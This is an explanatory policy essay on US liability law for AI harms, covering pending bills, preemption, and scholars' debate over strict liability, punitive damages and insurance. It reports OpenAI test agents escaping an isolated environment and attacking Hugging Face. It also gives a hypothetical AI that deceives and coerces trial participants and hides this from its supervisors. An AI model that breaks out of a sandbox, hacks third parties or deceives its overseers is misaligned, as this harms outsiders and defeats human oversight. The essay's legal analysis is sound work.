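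Supporters of the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Durbin argue that the prospect of lawsuits will change how companies build AI. In a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin accuses technology companies of designing chatbots for profit at the expense of users' safety. Hawley compares AI to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures their child. But *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

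The bill's basic rules are conventional. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces them partly to a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that promotes business-friendly state legislation. Critics have a better case against the bill's reach, because a two-person firm with a route planner would face the same claims as OpenAI, including claims for distress and reputational injury, and for events before the bill passed.

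### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The incident shifted the debate in Congress from chatbots that harm their users to agents that harm third parties.

Two lawsuits followed in California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los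 Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Product liability fits this incident poorly because the doctrine concerns products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was still testing these agents. The AI LEAD Act has the same limitation, since it judges a design at the time of sale or distribution. Hugging Face may also have no right to sue under the act because it is a company. A negligence claim does not depend on a sale, so it would be a more natural choice for the victim of an escaped test model.

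Criminal law has a different gap, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. In civil cases, California bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, includes a similar rule in a model bill. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case under such a rule.

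Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that victims might already have claims for negligence or defective products, or under laws against unfair business practices. He still wanted legislation because he expected the courts to produce years of confusing decisions. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack kills or seriously injures someone.

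### Rival bills

Four other proposals would distribute the cost of AI harm differently.

| Proposal | Who pays | Standard | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Usually the professional who used the tool | Developer liable only for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Errors in professional services to a client |
| Trump America AI Act (March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Reasonable care | Foreseeable harm from AI |
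| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Carelessness or recklessness, depending on the account | Hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Developers | Strict liability | Harm caused by AI agents |

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would give AI developers immunity from liability under certain conditions. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a developer would have to publish documentation and tell professionals about the tool's known limitations and failure modes. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis would then have to sue the doctor. That makes sense if the doctor could have caught the error with the information supplied, but otherwise the doctor may not have been careless either, and the patient could receive no compensation.

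The Trump America AI Act is a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's duty of care as a move towards product liability. In substance, the duty is close to ordinary negligence, so it would help victims mainly if it gave them better access to courts or evidence.

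Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded to the Hugging Face attack with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law and carry civil and criminal penalties. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the developer's offence as reckless design. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives a lower threshold, under which the developer failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, while recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. A developer that never tested its agent's hacking skills would therefore have a better defence under a recklessness standard.

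The CLAIM Act would go furthest. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented it as a discussion draft on 7 October in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Those features suit a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim never used the agents and could not have protected itself by choosing a different product. The victim would also not have to argue about which safeguards a careful laboratory would have built.

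### The White House and state law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Eastland, Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, believe existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. On 9 October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify a penalty for refusing.

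The administration's National AI Policy Framework, published in March 2026, would make some of these lawsuits harder to win. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it holds that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive litigation. The framework is compatible with Bessent's statement if developers are liable only for their own failures. But many of the hardest cases involve both a user's misuse and a safeguard the developer could have added. The AI LEAD Act would let claimants sue over foreseeable misuse, while a broad exemption for third-party misuse could block such cases from the start.

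Relying on lawsuits instead of safety rules also makes claims more expensive to bring. Safety rules give courts a benchmark, and under the AI LEAD Act, breaching one would establish a defect. Without such rules, each claimant has to pay experts to show what a safer system would have looked like.

Most American product liability is state law, so federal preemption could decide whether these claims survive. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Senator Chris Murphy's office says the order threatens states with the loss of federal funds, and he has co-sponsored a bill to repeal it. The order alone cannot abolish a victim's right to sue under state tort law, but Congress can. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. ArentFox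 Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, partly because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

The wording of such a clause could determine whether it blocks lawsuits as well as state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked tort claims over devices that regulators had approved. A clause that displaced state "requirements" for AI could likewise block a claim like Garcia's, even if Congress meant only to displace state regulation. The White House framework would let states enforce their own laws on children, consumers and public safety. The Trump America AI Act draft would displace some state AI rules but let states pass stronger protections. The law firm Barnes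 & Thornburg expects the draft's savings clause, which preserves other laws, to leave considerable room for general state law.

As of 6 December 2026, none of the liability proposals has become law. The AI LEAD Act was introduced on 29 September 2025 and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. The RISE Act is also a formal bill, while the Trump America AI Act and the CLAIM Act were published only as drafts. Reports conflict on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

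## Does liability make companies safer, and could it help prevent a catastrophe?

The liability bills in Congress and the White House's preference for lawsuits rest on the idea that companies take more care when they expect to pay for injuries. The evidence from older industries is mixed. Lawsuits have exposed some dangerous products but have also driven useful ones off the market.

### Aircraft, implants and vaccines

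In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued that product liability does little for the safety of many widely sold goods. Companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators often set safety standards. Many victims have insurance that covers at least part of their loss. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that getting one dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

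John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had dismissed deterrence on too little evidence. Goldberg and Zipursky also made an argument that accident statistics cannot settle, which is that tort law lets an injured person hold the company that wronged her to account, while an insurance payment does not.

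In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the manufacturers of small planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit to measure the effect of liability, and found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed it. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The result is weak evidence about whether liability improves new designs, because the designs of these planes were already decades old.

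Around 1990, a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in them. Large chemical companies then stopped selling materials to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

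Vaccines have a similar history, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and cites research crediting a legal shield for manufacturers with reviving the industry. But he also cites evidence that lawsuits helped to prompt car recalls, because claimants' lawyers investigated the faults. In several studies he cites, bad publicity from litigation deterred companies more than the damages did.

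The implant case applies most directly to AI. A developer might earn a few thousand dollars by supplying its model to a start-up that builds a diagnostic tool, but face millions in claims if the tool fails. Like the chemical companies, it may decide the customer is not worth the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker where AI harms strangers, who cannot punish the developer by buying from someone else. It is also weaker because the United States has few safety rules for the most capable models. Shavell favours strict liability for dangerous activities that injure strangers, so his scepticism about liability for consumer products is compatible with a stricter rule for AI disasters.

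### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for using liability to reduce catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that American tort law gives developers too little reason to avoid causing disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He returned to the subject after the Hugging Face break-in, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

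Part of the problem is that carelessness is hard to prove. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, according to Weil's summary of the 2024 paper *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so the only effective precaution may have been not to build or release the system. Weil says that courts do not count this as a reasonable precaution. A claim for defective design would face the same obstacle, because the claimant could not point to a safer alternative. Strict liability removes this obstacle and gives developers a reason to look for new precautions.

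Ramakrishnan disagrees with this account of negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find that a developer was careless to release a model at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence was that it had tested thoroughly.

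This only partly closes the gap that Weil describes. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easier case than a model that helps millions of people but carries a small chance of disaster. Jurors would have to decide whether those benefits justified the release, and many might hesitate to condemn a product they use themselves.

### A disaster larger than the developer

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose an AI system has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $100 million, so society would want the developer to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose, and its expected cost is only $2 million. The developer is judgment-proof for the rest of the harm, meaning it is unable to pay the damages a court could award.

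Weil's solution is to collect the missing money earlier. Some AI failures will cause limited harm but reveal that the system could have caused a disaster. In such cases he would have courts add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the disaster that did not happen. If a warning accident of this kind has a 10 per cent chance, punitive damages of $1 billion give the developer an expected cost of $100 million. (Slightly less would do, because it already expects to lose $2 million in the disaster itself.)

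In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive another $20 million, an equal share of the $2 billion.

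That award matches the risk only if an accident like the trial was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be ten times larger, or $20 billion in total, which is everything the developer in the earlier example owns.

The scheme therefore depends on warning accidents being fairly common. In the first example, if the chance of one fell below 0.5 per cent, the award needed would be more than the developer is worth. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers do not expect such accidents. The Hugging Face break-in suggests such accidents can happen. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the known loss of data as fairly benign, but cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible.

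Courts must also be able to estimate the risk. If jurors put the chance of disaster at 0.001 per cent when it was really 0.01 per cent, they would award $100 million instead of $1 billion. If they erred as far in the other direction, the award would equal half the company's value. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that jurors have the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But they can learn more from one accident about the kind of failure than about the odds of a far larger one.

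Another difficulty is that a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For instance, it could train the system never to deceive trial participants without changing whatever made the system willing to deceive its supervisors. Weil would limit punitive damages to cases in which the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That makes sense in theory, but the jury would have another hard question to answer.

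American law would have to change considerably. Courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A statute might not be enough, however. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation, and those in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation.

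### Would negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan argues that when the damages from a disaster would bankrupt a developer, strict liability gives it less reason to take care than negligence does. A careful developer can escape liability under a negligence rule and survive, but strict liability would bankrupt it however careful it had been.

He gives figures for a developer worth $5 billion whose system could cause $200 billion of harm. The first two columns of numbers below are his, and the other two follow from them.

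| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost if liable | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing after a disaster. This costs less than paying for the basic programme and remaining liable, so the developer chooses the advanced programme.

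Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but on these figures it would not. If courts demanded that programme, a developer interested only in profit would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would choose the basic one and risk being held liable. When damages could bankrupt a company, a negligence rule helps only if adequate care is cheap compared with what the company stands to lose.

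Liability can make a failing company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has already caused a ruinous accident may gamble on a risky new model before the case reaches judgment, because success could save the company and failure would add little to its losses.

### Two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exclude narrow tools. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* would apply state product liability law to these models. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would impose strict liability for disasters, even if the model had no defect.

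| | Product bill | Catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | A defect that caused the harm | That the model caused catastrophic harm |
| Harm covered | Whatever state product liability law covers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who can be liable | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |
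| Models that others have altered | Developer liable unless the change was substantial and unforeseeable | After releasing a model's weights, developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years |

Under the product bill, courts looking for a defect should consider factors such as human control over the model, safety and security protocols, and testing before release. This would help a claimant who can show that the developer skipped a test, but it would be less help to someone injured by a model that had passed every available test.

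The catastrophe bill removes that obstacle, but a developer may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. One worth $20 billion would pay only $20 billion towards a $1 trillion loss, and the institute's summary mentions neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance. Unless all 100 participants in Weil's clinical trial died, the case would fall below the bill's thresholds, and the victims would have to prove a defect or carelessness. Weil's scheme depends on making developers pay in such cases.

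### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance is one way to make a developer face the cost sooner. Weil proposes that legislatures increase the required coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could not deploy the model unless it could buy an affordable policy or raise enough capital from investors instead. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it might be more cautious than a chief executive who dismisses the risk.

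Insurance depends on liability, since a company has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI that had presented insurance as a way to make companies bear their costs even without liability.

Insurers have improved safety before. In the 2010s they struggled to assess the risk of cyberattacks, and their caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But many are withdrawing from AI cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Start-ups are competing to offer dedicated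 cover, but they have few past losses on which to base their prices.

No ordinary insurance policy would cover $1 trillion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which spread large losses among investors. They put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require licensed developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover. A $10 billion bond would pay for only 1 per cent of the loss in the example, so the bond might be most useful because the price investors demand would give outsiders a rough measure of the risk.

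Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. A compulsory policy there could not cover these damages, which are central to Weil's scheme, unless lawmakers also changed that rule.

### When a criminal uses the model

Many of the worst scenarios involve a person who wants to cause harm. Courts may decide that this person's crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the injury, and the criminal rarely has enough money to compensate the victims. In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) therefore urged Congress to make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

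A general rule of strict liability for misuse would be too broad. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay merely because its model taught well. A developer that had to pay in such cases would train the model to refuse many harmless requests, including ordinary questions about safe doses of medicine.

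Weil proposes subsidising useful AI separately to address worries about lost benefits. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change how the model treats a particular question. The developer would keep the grant even if the model refused to answer, so it would still have reason to make the model refuse. This is a strong argument against strict liability for everyday misuse. It is weaker against a rule like Arnold's, because the public loses little if a model refuses to help design a pathogen.

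Liability is harder to apply to models with open weights. The weights are a model's numerical parameters, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs of its use. Liability might therefore favour publishing the weights, which is the riskier form of release. Arnold notes that if developers had to pay for harm done with stolen weights but not with published ones, they could avoid liability by publishing. The catastrophe bill's five-year rule addresses this, but victims would still have to trace the attack to the model.

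Lawsuits cannot make companies pay for some of the harms they help cause. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes to release something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

### Courts or regulators

Lawsuits come after the injury and take years. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a statute could influence them before the first accident. He also doubts that regulators know enough to write good rules for a technology that even the companies do not fully understand. Dickinson adds that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies update old rules too slowly.

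Courts are also short of expertise. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test models. To help claimants, he would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself.

Causation is also hard to prove. A claimant who shows that the developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented her injury. Weil sees this as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have relaxed the rules on proof when whole groups of victims would otherwise lose, as they did for people with cancer caused by asbestos. Those courts had thousands of similar cases to learn from, but a court dealing with an unprecedented AI accident would not.

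Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. A test that reveals a risk can help show that the developer took care, but it also gives claimants evidence that the developer knew about it. Strict liability does not solve this, because the test results could still help prove causation or justify punitive damages. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, but doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law should govern AI instead. By 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and regulation was urgent.

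Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would combine the common law with disclosure. Under his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and who had "material control" of the system. Material control means both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. This would tend to favour developers that publish weights, since they usually lose such control, but the draft creates no presumption either way.

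The draft would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would describe how they test for catastrophic risks and when they would stop training or deploying a model. The draft would also block new state rules for developers on certain subjects, including mental health, for three years, but it would leave ordinary tort claims in place.

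If a developer published a framework, claimants could judge the developer's conduct against it, and the developer would find it harder to claim it didn't know the risks. But the developer would write its own criteria for stopping, and the draft gives no outsider the power to block a release. Ramakrishnan wants the law to give regulators or independent experts the authority to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt.
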